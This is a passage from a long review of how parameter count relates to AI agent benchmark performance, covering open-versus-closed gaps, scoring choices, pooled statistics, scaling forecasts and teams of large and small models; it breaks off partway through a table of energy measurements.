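Every score is a multiple of 1/267, which suggests 89 tasks with three attempts at each. The highest and lowest scores in the table would then differ by 12 attempts out of 267, which could be chance. Fable 5.1 cost six times as much per test as Opus 5.5 and scored no better, but this test is now too easy to show much about what a more expensive model can do.

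### The best closed and open models

The gap between closed and open models in OSWorld-Pro is much larger than the gaps between tiers. The best open model completed 55.1% of the tasks, 23 points fewer than Opus 4.8. Since the sizes of the open models are known, their results also show how poorly size predicts the order:

| Open model | Total parameters | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 125B | 55.1% |
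| Kimi K3 | 2.8T | 39.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27B | 32.1% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 428B | 28.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 122B | 16.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 27B | 10.2% |

Kimi K3 has 22 times as many parameters as the model that beat it. Poor mouse control probably explains much of its weak performance, since only 42% of its clicks advanced a subgoal, compared with 85% or more for the Claude and GPT-5.6 models. Qwen's scores more than tripled between generations at both 27B and about 125B parameters. Size may still help within a generation, as Qwen 3.8 Flash Next did much better than the 27B version, though Flash Next is a mixture of experts and the 27B version is dense.

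*Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found an even wider gap. It tested ten vision-language models on the Embodied Agent Arena, whose 1,000 cases range from judging distances to controlling simulated robots. The planning part has 157 household, navigation and science tasks. An agent succeeds only if every condition of the goal holds at the end, so it fails if it heats an object but leaves it in the wrong place.

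| Model | Spatial reasoning | Planning | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 69.4% | 80.3% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (closed) | 71.6% | 70.1% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 67.5% | 48.4% | 47.8% |
| Qwen-Max (closed) | 68.9% | 36.9% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (open) | 51.6% | 31.2% | 20.9% |
| Qwen 397B (open) | 50.6% | 19.1% | 9.9% |
| Qwen 27B (open) | 48.0% | 19.1% | 11.0% |

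The best closed model led the best open one by 20 points in spatial reasoning and 49 in planning. However, planning scores differed almost as much among the closed models. Qwen-Max judged spatial relations about as well as Astra but completed fewer than half as many plans. The two open Qwen models tied in planning, although one has about 15 times as many parameters as the other. The study didn't include Kimi K3 or any other open model known to have more than a trillion parameters, so it may understate what open models can do.

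The gap can also be expressed as the lag between a closed model reaching a score and an open model matching it. This lag also depends on the test. Claude Opus 4.7, available by April 2026, completed 76.7% of the OSWorld-Pro tasks. None of the open models had reached that score by September, so they were at least five months behind on that test. On AgentFloor's short tool tasks, a 26B open model had already caught up with GPT-5 from the year before, and on some security work there is no measurable lag.

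### How a change of metric reverses the order

The security result comes from *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues, 2026), which tested 19 open and seven closed models on 50 tasks. In each task, the agent reads a report about a hacking campaign, works out which logs would have recorded the attack, searches them and writes a rule to detect it. The benchmark normally allows 70 messages, and an agent that uses them all gets zero for the whole task, including the stages it has already passed.

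With that limit, Kimi K3 came first with 0.69 out of 1, 0.01 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. Garg and colleagues then allowed 300 messages, which was enough for every model to finish. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had run out of messages on 12 tasks, rose from 0.51 to 0.62. GLM-5.3-flash, another open model, now came first with 0.74, followed by Kimi K3 with 0.72 and the closed Grok 4.6 with 0.71. A separate run of GLM-5.3-flash scored 0.70, which would have put it third, so Garg and colleagues treat the leading models as tied.

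They also changed how they scored individual stages. In the stage where the agent identifies the attacker's techniques, the original score gives credit for a correct technique anywhere in the agent's output, including its reasoning, and doesn't penalize wrong guesses. The revised score counts only the techniques listed in the final rule. In the query stage, the original score requires at least two different searches to return data, while the revised one depends on whether the agent tested the search it finally submitted.

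| Model | Techniques, original | Techniques, revised | Queries, original | Queries, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-flash (open) | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (open) | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 5 (closed) | 0.71 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (closed) | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

On the original scores, both open models beat Terra at both stages. On the revised scores, Terra beats Nemotron at both, and GLM-5.3-flash keeps only a small lead over Terra on techniques. The order of Sol and Opus 5 also reverses. The GPT-5.6 models made few searches but nearly always tested the one they submitted, and the original score didn't reward that testing.

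The cost of a run predicted a model's overall score only when the comparison included weak models. The rank correlation between the two was 0.64 across all 26 models but 0.14 among the ten best. GLM-5.3-flash cost $2 for the 50 tasks and Opus 5 cost $50. The GPT-5.6 tiers ranked in the expected order, with Sol at 0.68, Terra at 0.65 and Luna at 0.55. Among the open models, however, the 27B version of Qwen 3.8 scored 0.68, slightly higher than the 2.4T version at 0.66.

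### Why the gap is not a measure of size

Size alone can't easily explain a gap that changes so much from one test to another. The leading closed models were level with the leading open ones on the security tasks, 23 points ahead on OSWorld-Pro and 49 points ahead on the arena's planning tasks. If the gap varied because size matters more for some tasks than for others, larger open models should also do much better than smaller ones on the tests with wide gaps, but in the arena a 397B model only tied with a 27B one.

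The closed models may not be larger than the open ones. Kimi K3 has 2.8T parameters, more than the upper end of Li's interval for Sonnet 5's size, yet Sonnet 5 completed almost twice as many OSWorld-Pro tasks. Li's estimate may be too low because of refusals, so Sonnet 5 may not actually be the smaller model. Still, a closed model's lead doesn't necessarily come from having more parameters.

Closed developers may have better training data for operating computers, or spend more on reinforcement learning for agents. The large gains between Qwen generations at the same size show how much such changes can improve a model. To separate these effects from size, a developer would have to publish each tier's parameter count and training method, and test the tiers with the same harness and the same amount of thinking.

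## Statistical comparisons across size classes and many models

Developers rarely publish enough about their models for a controlled comparison, so researchers often pool many existing models and hope that differences in training average out. The simplest method is to sort the models into size classes and compare the class averages. A more careful method is to fit a statistical model that separates the effect of size from the effects of other differences.

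### Worker ratings of 41 models

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) compared 41 models on ordinary work tasks. The tasks come from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and include only those where GPT-4 judged that a language model could reduce the time needed by at least 10%. GPT-5 turned each task into short, realistic scenarios containing all the necessary information, and the models answered in up to 700 words. The results cover 6,648 tasks.

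People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that a model had written them. A rating of 7 or higher meant a manager would accept the answer without edits as at least minimally sufficient. Of the 60,845 ratings, 60% were 7 or higher. The raters also estimated how long each task would take a person.

To choose a varied set of models, Mertens and colleagues grouped them as small (under 20B total parameters), medium (30B to 120B) or big (over 200B), with extra groups for older and unusual models. But they split their results by size at a single cutoff of 100B. Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B therefore count as medium in the selection but small in the results, while Claude Sonnet 4 moves from medium to large.

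On a task of median length, which takes a person 2 hours and 45 minutes, their fitted curves give a success rate of 64% for large models and 56% for small ones. Part of that gap could come from release dates, since 14 of the 20 large models date from 2025, compared with 11 of the 21 small ones. Mertens and colleagues therefore also estimated the effects of size and release date together. Their coefficients imply these gains over an older, small model:

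| Time a person needs | Older small model | Gain from having over 100B parameters | Gain from a 2025 release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 60% | 8.8 points | 6.4 points |
| 1 hour | 55% | 7.4 points | 7.2 points |
| 8 hours | 50% | 5.5 points | 8.0 points |
| 40 hours | 45% | 3.8 points | 8.5 points |

Size helps most on short tasks, and its benefit declines by a statistically significant amount as tasks get longer. The benefit of a newer model rises slightly with task length, but not significantly. Mertens and colleagues suggest that long tasks may require extra training in how to combine short steps.

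This seems to contradict the idea of compounding errors, which predicts that a more accurate model should pull further ahead as tasks get longer, at least until both models mostly fail. But the models in this study never carried out a long task. They gave one answer per task, without tools, even when the work would take a person a week. The ratings therefore measure how well a model can write about a long task, which may depend much less on accuracy at each step.

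The size classes are also partly guesswork, because 21 of the 41 models are closed. Random sorting mistakes would make the gap between classes look too small. However, Mertens and colleagues count models of undisclosed size as "big" if they are "frontier-class." If some models count as big because they perform well, the comparison will exaggerate the benefit of size.

### One model in three classes

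Feng and colleagues set much lower size limits in Plan-Bench, their test of planning from images. Their small models have about 2B to 4B parameters and their medium ones 7B to 12B. Their large class contains dense models of 27B to 31B and mixtures of experts with up to 35B in total. Gemma 4 31B is large in this study, but Mertens and colleagues would class it as medium under the limits they used to choose models and as small under the limits they used to report results.

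Plan-Bench has 699 questions, of which 230 test multi-step planning. They ask for things like a route, a way to rearrange objects, or an order of actions that respects given constraints. These are the average scores on the planning questions for the open-weight models, first for the whole class and then without the recent Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 models:

| Class | Number of models | Average planning score | Average without Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 |
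|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | 19% | 7% |
| Medium | 12 | 23% | 19% |
| Large | 6 | 46% | 27% |

Larger size classes do better with or without the recent Qwen models, but the size of the gaps depends heavily on this one developer's models. They make up half of the large class and only one twelfth of the medium class. Leaving them out reduces the gap between medium and large from 23 points to 8, and increases the gap between small and medium from 3 points to 12.

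### How a pooled trend can reverse

An uneven mix of families can even make the overall trend point the wrong way. The following numbers are invented. Suppose one developer released a family in 2024 and another released a better-trained family of mostly smaller models in 2026:

| Family (invented) | 2B | 8B | 32B | 128B | 512B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, 2024 | – | – | 20% | 26% | 32% |
| Newer, 2026 | 40% | 46% | 52% | – | – |

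Within each family, every doubling of size adds 3 points. But a straight line fitted to all six models falls by 1.8 points per doubling, because the smallest models are all new and the largest are all old. Comparing size classes is misleading in the same way. When the classes are split at 100B parameters, the small models average 39.5% and the large ones 29%.

If the analysis gives each family its own starting level, it recovers the correct effect of size, a gain of 3 points per doubling of parameter count, and estimates a 32-point advantage for the newer family at any given size. This works only because both families include several sizes. If each developer had released just one model, no analysis could separate the effect of size from that of generation.

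### What else the classes hide

Real model generations can differ by as much as those in the invented example. Qwen3-VL 8B scored 17.9% on Plan-Bench overall and Qwen3.5 9B scored 49.2%, although both are in the medium class. Qwen3.5 4B scored 43.2%, almost the same as Gemma 4 31B at 43.5%.

Thinking can also change how the size classes rank, because some models benefit from it much more than others. Feng and colleagues tested ten models with thinking on and off. Turning it on raised overall accuracy by 4.9 points for Gemma 4 12B and by 32.6 points for Kimi K3. The average gain on multi-step planning was 31.1 points, about twice the gain on questions about spatial relations and viewpoints.

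Grouping models by total parameters also mixes models that do very different amounts of computation. Mertens and colleagues class OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B as large and the dense Llama 3.1 70B as small, although GPT-OSS uses only 5.1B parameters per token and Llama uses about 14 times as many. On Plan-Bench, a Qwen3.5 model with 35B total and 3B active parameters scored 49.5%, about the same as the dense 9B model and below the dense 27B model's 55.9%. In the InternVL3.5 family, the 30B mixture of experts scored 17.6%, slightly below the dense 8B model's 19.6%. Feng and colleagues cite this family as an example of improvement with size, but their example stops at the 8B model.

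A test that is too easy can hide a difference in ability. In one Plan-Bench experiment, models had to work out how objects were arranged from a single helpful view of a scene. Qwen3.5 2B scored 93.2% and Qwen3.8 27B scored 90.9%. When Feng and colleagues added four misleading views, the smaller model's score fell to 22.7% and the larger model's to 68.2%.

Tests that are too hard have the opposite problem. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested fourteen open-weight models in a two-agent game. Each agent can answer an easy question for a small reward, or pay to look up a hidden danger in the other agent's case and warn about it. The team succeeds if both agents then choose their best safe option. Eight of the fourteen models never succeeded, and eleven did worse than random play, which succeeded 11.7% of the time.

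Team success in that game doesn't follow size closely. OLMo 3.1 32B succeeded 27.3% of the time and Qwen3 4B 21.3%, but Qwen3.6 27B succeeded only 0.9% of the time. Across the fourteen models, the correlation between team success and the logarithm of active parameters is about 0.48, with a 95% interval from about −0.07 to 0.80. Leaving out the largest model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, lowers the correlation to 0.33, similar to the 0.36 that Mittal found for step accuracy. We can't tell from either figure whether size has a strong effect, a modest one or none.

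Some of these failures had little to do with deciding whether to help. Mistral NeMo 12B followed the required format only 7.4% of the time, and Qwen3.5 9B only 13.7%. With a longer output limit, Qwen3.5 9B followed the format much more often but still never succeeded, so a model can have a real weakness as well as a poor fit with the harness.

The harness can matter as much as any difference between size classes. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, run in their own simple harness, solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. With the best public harness known to use it, the same model solved 62.2%.

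Having many models or ratings can make a comparison look more certain than it is. Models in one family share data and methods, so five sizes of Qwen3 are not five independent pieces of evidence about size. Mertens and colleagues group the ratings by participant when calculating their margins of error, which accounts for differences between participants but not for the chance that another set of 41 models would have given a different result.

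### Slopes within families

A sound comparison estimates the effect of size within each family and then reports how much that effect varies between families. A common way to write this is

log-odds of success = a + b × log₂(N)

where N is the parameter count, a is a separate starting level for each family, and b is the gain for each doubling of size. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Working with their logarithm stops the predicted success rate from going below 0% or above 100%.

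Five families in Plan-Bench include at least two sizes that aren't mixtures of experts. Comparing the smallest and largest of these gives the following gains in overall accuracy:

| Family | Sizes | Accuracy | Gain per doubling | Odds multiplied by, per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 2B to 8B | 13.2% to 17.9% | 2.4 points | 1.2 |
| InternVL3.5 | 2B to 8B | 12.6% to 19.6% | 3.5 points | 1.3 |
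| NEO | 2B to 9B | 8.3% to 18.6% | 4.7 points | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5 | 2B to 27B | 20.2% to 55.9% | 9.5 points | 1.5 |
| Gemma 4 | 12B to 31B | 28.5% to 43.5% | 11.0 points | 1.6 |

The average gain is about 6 points per doubling in size, with a 95% interval from about 1.5 to 11 points. Size therefore seems to help on this test, but how much is very uncertain even with 699 questions, because there are only five model families and two of them come from Qwen.

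The families' gains look more alike when measured in odds than in percentage points. The largest gain in points is almost five times the smallest, but the odds multipliers range only from 1.2 to 1.6. The three families with small gains in points all scored below 20%, where a given improvement in ability adds few correct answers.

A single slope can still hide differences in how much a family gains between sizes. Qwen3.5 gained 23 points from 2B to 4B, but only about 5 points per doubling from 4B to 9B and 4 from 9B to 27B. When a family has enough sizes, reporting the separate steps along with the slope is better.

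### A few abilities behind many scores

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) proposed a way to pool data from different model families without assuming that parameter count affects performance equally in each. They collected scores for 77 base models in 21 families on eight standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. They used principal component analysis to find the few weighted averages of these scores that account for most of the differences between models.

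One weighted average accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three accounted for about 97%. Ruan and colleagues interpret the three averages as general ability, reasoning and programming. A model's values on these averages, written S, can then be used in place of its scores on all eight tests.

The method connects training to agent performance in two steps. Within each family, ability rises with the logarithm of training compute:

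S ≈ θ × log(C) + ν

Here C is training compute, and θ and ν, which differ for each family, describe how efficiently the family turns compute into ability. That efficiency may depend on things like data quality. For general ability, this line fitted well within each family, with an R² above 0.9.

The other step converts ability into a score on a new task:

score ≈ σ(β · S + α)

Both β and α depend on the task but are the same for every family. The function σ is the S-shaped curve used in the item response model for planning questions. On this curve, an improvement that raises a success rate from 50% to 73% would raise a 2% rate only to about 5%. A skill can therefore seem to appear suddenly at a certain size even though the underlying ability has been rising steadily.

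Parameter count affects the method's predictions only through training compute, which is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. An 8B model trained on 15 trillion tokens uses about as much compute as a 70B model trained on 1.7 trillion. If the two models come from equally efficient families, the method predicts about the same ability for both, although one is almost nine times as large.

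Ruan and colleagues tested the method on two agent benchmarks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. They fitted the curve to the weaker models and used it to predict the scores of the best ones (GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, GPT-4 on AgentBoard). The predictions were accurate, even though these models scored more than 10 points above the others. Programming ability had a large weight on both benchmarks.

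This is good evidence that agent performance in 2023 followed general and programming ability, but it comes from only three held-out scores. It is only indirect evidence about size, because the curve predicts GPT-4's agent score from its scores on other tests, and OpenAI has not disclosed how many parameters GPT-4 has.

Ruan and colleagues observed the pooling problem directly in their other experiments. On tasks such as arithmetic and unscrambling words, training compute pooled across families predicted the stronger models' scores much less accurately than the ability measures did. They attribute this to some families gaining more ability than others from the same compute.

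### Forecasting agents without knowing their size

Pimpale and colleagues forecast the best agent scores at a future date without using parameter count. They first tested six methods on past results from 38 models. The best method predicted general ability from release date, then predicted the benchmark score from general ability. Its typical error was 8.2 percentage points, compared with 10.5 for the best method that started from training compute. Very few of the 38 models were the best available when they came out, so this difference could be due to chance.

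For the actual forecasts they used a similar method, with ratings from Chatbot Arena in place of general ability. On that site, people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast these scores for January 2026:

| Benchmark | With a simple harness | With the best public harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 54% | 87% |
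| Cybench (computer security) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (AI research; a human expert scores 1) | 0.73 | – |

The forecast of 54% now looks too low. Klear-AgentForge's 32B agent solved 55.2% of SWE-bench Verified in 2025, and Qin and colleagues measured 74.0% for MiMo-V2.5 in 2026 with an ordinary harness. Neither result tests the forecast exactly, because the 32B agent was trained specifically for such tasks and the MiMo-V2.5 result may date from after January. They also don't show whether the best harnesses reached 87%.

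Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low. They fitted the trend mostly to models from before developers began training models to reason at length. No trend over time would predict a change like that, and neither would a trend in parameter count.

*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary test questions can still predict the agent scores of much newer models. The study used 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, and four agent benchmarks, three of which involve software. For each benchmark, a program chose 100 questions from 19 cheaper tests that involve no agent loop. Song and colleagues excluded one model at a time, chose the questions using the other 13, and predicted the excluded model's agent score.

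The predictions were off by an average of 3.8 percentage points and cost less than 1% as much as running the agents. They ranked 84% of model pairs correctly. The ranking was less reliable on SWE-bench Verified, where the rank correlation was 0.67 although the average error was only 2.1 points. The models' scores there were probably close together, so small errors changed their order.

The questions that predict a score don't necessarily test the skills the task requires. Many of the questions selected to predict scores on SWE-bench Verified were visual puzzles, although that benchmark involves no images. Song and colleagues explain that most of the models already handled the coding questions well, so those questions didn't distinguish between them. Choosing from almost 60,000 questions with only 13 models also carries some risk of finding patterns by chance, although testing on a model left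 out of the selection guards against this.

PACE is therefore useful for a developer who wants to screen a new model cheaply, but it provides little evidence about the effect of size. All 14 models were recent and strong, and the predictions did not use parameter count. Song and colleagues also expect larger errors for models trained in very different ways, which might include a 4B model trained only to book flights.

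### Ability per parameter over time

The number of parameters needed for a given level of ability has been falling. According to the "densing law", ability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. Li illustrates this with a 7B model from 2026 that matches a 70B model from 2023 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

That example implies a much slower rate. Going from 70B to 7B in three years is a tenfold gain per parameter, or a doubling about every 11 months. Doubling every 3.5 months would make each parameter more than 1,000 times as effective over the same period. Some of the gain may also come from developers training their models on similar questions, in which case it wouldn't carry over fully to unfamiliar agent tasks.

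Li argues that the law applies to skills such as reasoning and following instructions, but not to factual recall. Better training can teach a model a more compact procedure for solving a problem, but the model still has to store each obscure fact.

To check this, Li tested 100 open-weight models with known release dates on the obscure-fact questions he used to estimate the size of closed models. If the densing law applied to recall, accuracy at a fixed size should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points per month. It rose by 0.13 points, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so there may have been no improvement.

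If accuracy rises by about 16 points for each tenfold increase in size, as Li estimates, the top of that interval implies that factual capacity per parameter grew by a factor of at most about 1.8 per year. The densing law would give a factor of about 11. The test covers only rare facts recalled without a search tool, but such knowledge should depend most on storage.

These results affect how to compare models from different years. Suppose an 8B model comes out a year after a 70B model. If ability per parameter doubles every 3.5 months, the newer model should reason about as well as an 86B model from the earlier year, which would put it ahead of the 70B model. If the doubling takes 11 months, it should reason only about as well as a 17B model from that year, and probably worse than the 70B model. Either way, it would know far fewer obscure facts than the older model.

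The newer model therefore has its best chance of outperforming the older one on tasks that supply the facts or let the agent look them up, while the older model is more likely to do better when the agent has to rely on memory.

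## Systems that combine large and small models, and evidence from use

Most of the agents discussed so far ran on a single model. A developer can also combine several, for example by having a large model lead a task while small ones do parts of it. Changing the size of one model at a time helps show which parts of the task need a large model.

### The argument for small models

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper, argues that small models are good enough for many of the calls an agent makes. It counts a model as small if it runs fast enough for one user on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant most models under 10 billion parameters.

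Its main reason is that an agent uses only a narrow part of what a general model can do. The agent's instructions confine the model to a few repeated jobs, such as writing tool calls in one fixed format. Fine-tuning a small model for such a job takes only a few GPU-hours, and the training examples can come from the agent's own logs. The paper estimates that a 7B model costs 10 to 30 times less to run than a model with 70B to 175B parameters. It recommends keeping large models for open conversation and general reasoning.

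The most common objection is that a large model understands language better than a small one of the same generation, even on a narrow task. The paper replies that fine-tuning can make up the difference, that small models can reason for longer with the same compute, and that agents break hard problems into simple parts. The results on trained tool selection support the reply about fine-tuning for that one kind of job. The reply about simple parts assumes that the problem is divided well. If dividing it takes a large model, the argument supports small helpers but not agents made up only of small models.

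Another objection is that other costs could cancel out the savings from using small models. A provider that serves one large model to many customers can keep its machines busy, while a company with several specialized small models may leave its machines idle and still has to pay people to maintain the models. The paper accepts that this could happen and leaves the question open.

### Main agents and sub-agents in search

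Cai, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Think Big, Search Small*, tested the two roles separately on questions that often need several linked facts. A main agent breaks the question into smaller ones, sub-agents search Wikipedia and report back, and a fixed 32B model writes the final answer from the reports. For one question, about an earl's paternal grandmother, the main agent should ask who his father was and then who the father's mother was. A 1.7B main agent asked about the earl's mother first, so the sub-agent's answers were correct but did not lead to the paternal grandmother.

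These are the percentages of answers that matched the correct one exactly:

| Main agent | With 1.7B sub-agents | With sub-agents the same size as the main agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 27.9 | 27.9 | – |
| Qwen3 4B | 28.0 | 27.3 | −0.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 29.6 | 31.7 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 32.3 | 36.6 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 33.9 | 36.9 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284B total) | 39.2 | 41.8 | 2.6 |

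With 1.7B sub-agents, replacing the smallest main agent with the largest added 11.3 points. With DeepSeek as the main agent, the same change to the sub-agents added only 2.6. Cai and colleagues conclude that breaking down the question is the bottleneck. The last step in the table also changes the model family, from Qwen3 to DeepSeek, but the main agent's size made more difference within Qwen3 too. Going from 1.7B to 32B added 6.1 points for the main agent and 1.3 for DeepSeek's sub-agents.

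However, the imbalance is much weaker when the main agent is a mid-sized model. When both roles start with 1.7B models, switching the main agent to a 14B model adds 4.4 points, and then switching the sub-agents to 14B models adds another 4.3. A strong main agent may depend less on its sub-agents because it asks narrower questions, or notices a poor report and asks again. The sub-agents also had at most three turns for each question, which left little room for errors to compound.

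Training mattered more than size in the sub-agent role. Before fine-tuning, the 1.7B model almost never searched a second time, while a much stronger DeepSeek model did so in 40% of cases. After fine-tuning on selected examples, including some that required a second search, the 1.7B model scored 41.8% with DeepSeek as the main agent, the same as when DeepSeek filled both roles.

### A team of small models against one large model

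Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, built a team of agents from Qwen3 8B. An orchestrator plans the work and passes parts of it to three sub-agents, which search the web, run code and read files. The table shows the percent correct for the team and for single agents that use the same tools directly. The single agents and the team's orchestrator think before acting.

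| Test | Single 8B agent | 8B team | Single 32B agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (assistant tasks with tools) | 21.8 | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| GPQA (expert science questions) | 45.5 | 58.6 | 60.1 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 40.0 | 55.0 | 45.0 |
| MuSiQue (questions with linked facts) | 13.0 | 14.0 | 15.0 |
| HLE (very hard academic questions) | 4.0 or less | 4.0 | 6.5 |

The 8B team roughly matches the 32B agent but doesn't clearly beat it. Its 10-point lead on AIME appears to be six problems out of 60, which could be chance. Dividing the work may explain only part of the team's improvement over the single 8B agent, because the team also had a structured memory that summarized its progress, while the single agents had to reread their whole history.

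Żywot and colleagues conclude that the orchestrator's capacity matters more than that of the sub-agents. Their GAIA results suggest that having the orchestrator's thinking switched on matters more than its size. Switching it on raised the 8B team's score from 12.7% to 23.0%. With thinking on throughout and 8B sub-agents, a 32B orchestrator scored 21.2% and an 8B one 24.8%.

The orchestrator's thinking also made the size of the sub-agents less important. Without thinking, an 8B orchestrator scored 7.9% with 1.7B sub-agents and 13.3% with 32B ones. With thinking, it scored 23.0% and 23.6%.

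Whether a team of agents does better than a single agent depends on the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared the two under the same overall limit on steps. In financial analysis, where agents can look into different sources at once, a team with a central coordinator raised average success from 34.9% to 63.1%. In a Minecraft crafting task, where each step depends on the one before, such a team lowered it from 56.8% to 28.2%.

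### Delegating the legwork

*Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that very small models can be useful in hard tasks. In its harness, an expensive closed model leads and can hand easy subtasks to a small model on the user's own hardware. In coding, the small model typically finds the relevant code, reads files and runs tests, and the lead model writes the fix. This saves money because the lead model rereads its whole context at every step, and only the small model's short report goes into that context.

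Adding a helper model cut the cost of GPT-6.1 Sol, the lead model, from $2.11 to about $0.70 per task on DeepSWE, a set of long software tasks. The saving was almost the same whether the helper had 27 billion or 2 billion parameters. Neither helper could have replaced Sol, since on 30 of these tasks the 27B model solved five alone and the 2B model solved none.

Much of the difference came from a short instruction for Sol to delegate investigation and testing but make the code changes itself. Sol normally delegates to copies of itself, so the first row below shows results without a small model. Costs are relative to Sol with its usual copies and no instruction, and exclude the cost of running the small models.

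| Helper | Solved without the instruction | Cost | Solved with the instruction | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 29 of 50 | 100% | 34 of 50 | 60% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 28 of 50 | 55% | 29 of 50 | 33% |
| MiniCPM5 2B | 22 of 50 | 51% | 30 of 50 | 34% |

The helper's size seems to matter little as long as the helper does only routine work. Sol solved about as many tasks with the 2B model as with the 27B model, though the 2B model made more calls (106 per task against 82). Without the instruction, Sol solved seven fewer tasks with the 2B helper than with copies of itself.

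Fifty tasks are too few to rule out a modest benefit from a stronger helper. Under the same instruction, Sol solved four or five more tasks with copies of itself than with a small model, a difference that could be real or due to chance. Across all three coding tests, Sol solved 138 of 175 tasks without a small model, 138 with the 27B helper and 139 with the 2B one, so any loss from using a small helper is probably slight.

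The savings also depend on how the lead model works. Claude Opus 5.5 plans more before it acts and does less legwork, so delegation reduced its cost only to 69% of the cost of working alone. Sol's cost fell to about 60% on tasks it could finish alone in fewer than 25 calls, and to about a quarter on tasks that took it more than 200. Delegation was slower. The median DeepSWE task took 38 minutes with the 27B helper, compared with 25 minutes without it.

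### Delegating the code itself

Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, found a similar division of labor with GPT-5.6 Sol as the lead and the cheaper Luna as its workers. The agents could run a program but not see its code, and had to recreate it. When the Luna workers only investigated the program and proposed designs, the team achieved 47.5% of an all-Sol team's improvement for 13.9% of the extra cost. When the Luna workers wrote the code, the team did worse than Sol alone.

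Samway and colleagues call the first kind of work planning, but much of it is exploration, because the workers try inputs to find out what the program does. The lead still decides what to build. A weaker lead also limited the team: with the mid-priced Terra leading Luna workers, the score was 10.3% below that of Sol alone. Because the models are grouped by price, the results show where a cheaper model is enough, but not how many parameters each role needs.

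*Beyond Benchmarks* (Jain, 2026), one independent researcher's account of several months' work, also reports poor results from handing the coding to a small model. In one study, Claude Opus 5.5 completed all 45 small coding trials by itself, but only 12 of 45 when it was supposed to delegate the code to a compressed Nemotron model with about 30B total and 3B active parameters. Each working result also cost less when Opus wrote the code itself.

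Some of those failures came from the harness. In Jain's delegation studies, a strict check rejected 36 pieces of code only because the worker model had changed parameter names in a function, and 19 of them passed the hidden tests when Jain ignored that rule. The records are private and the tasks few, so the exact rates mean little for other setups. Still, the results suggest that using a low-priced worker model can be expensive if the lead model has to check and redo its work.

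### When a smaller model uses more energy

Failed attempts can also cancel out the savings when a small model does a whole task alone. Siraj and Barbati (2026), in *When Is Smaller Greener?*, compare models by the energy they use per completed task, including failed attempts. One attempt at a task of L steps uses energy rL, where r is the energy per step. As in the horizon formula, it succeeds with probability p^L, so the average energy per completed task is

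rL / p^L

Suppose one model has 95% step accuracy and another 99%, and the first uses a tenth of the energy per call. Counting one call to the first model as one unit gives these figures:

| Steps | Success per attempt, 95% model | Success per attempt, 99% model | Energy per completed task, 95% model | Energy per completed task, 99% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 56 | 245 |
| 56 | 6% | 57% | 990 | 983 |
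| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 16,890 | 2,732 |

The two models use the same energy when L = ln(10) / ln(0.99/0.95), or about 56 steps. The less accurate model uses less energy on shorter tasks and more on longer ones. The same formula works for money or time, but the break-even length will differ if the ratio of the models' prices or speeds isn't the same as the ratio of their energy use.

In practice, the less accurate model may stop being worthwhile well before 56 steps. At that length it needs about 18 attempts per success, and the system has to detect each failure. If a mistake can't be undone, retrying isn't possible, and both models are reliable only on very short tasks.

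Other changes favor the less accurate model. If every failed attempt stops at its first mistake, the break-even point rises from 56 steps to about 81. If a program checks the work every ten steps and repeats only the part that failed, the less accurate model uses about 15% as much energy as the other, not counting the energy used by the checks, however long the task is. Dividing a task into parts that are easy to check could therefore help a small model more than a moderate increase in its size.

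### Measurements on 15 open models

Siraj and Barbati tested the formula on 15 open-weight models from 0.6B to 27B. In one task, the agent keeps the running total of a customer's order. In the other, it makes one tool call per request to change the customer's orders, and has to remember earlier changes. Each model did 15 runs of 150 steps on each task. These are some of the results, with energy in joules for the graphics card alone:

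| Model | Order total: step accuracy | Energy per step | Tool calls: step accuracy | Energy per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 98.0% | 30 J | 91.5% | 23 J |
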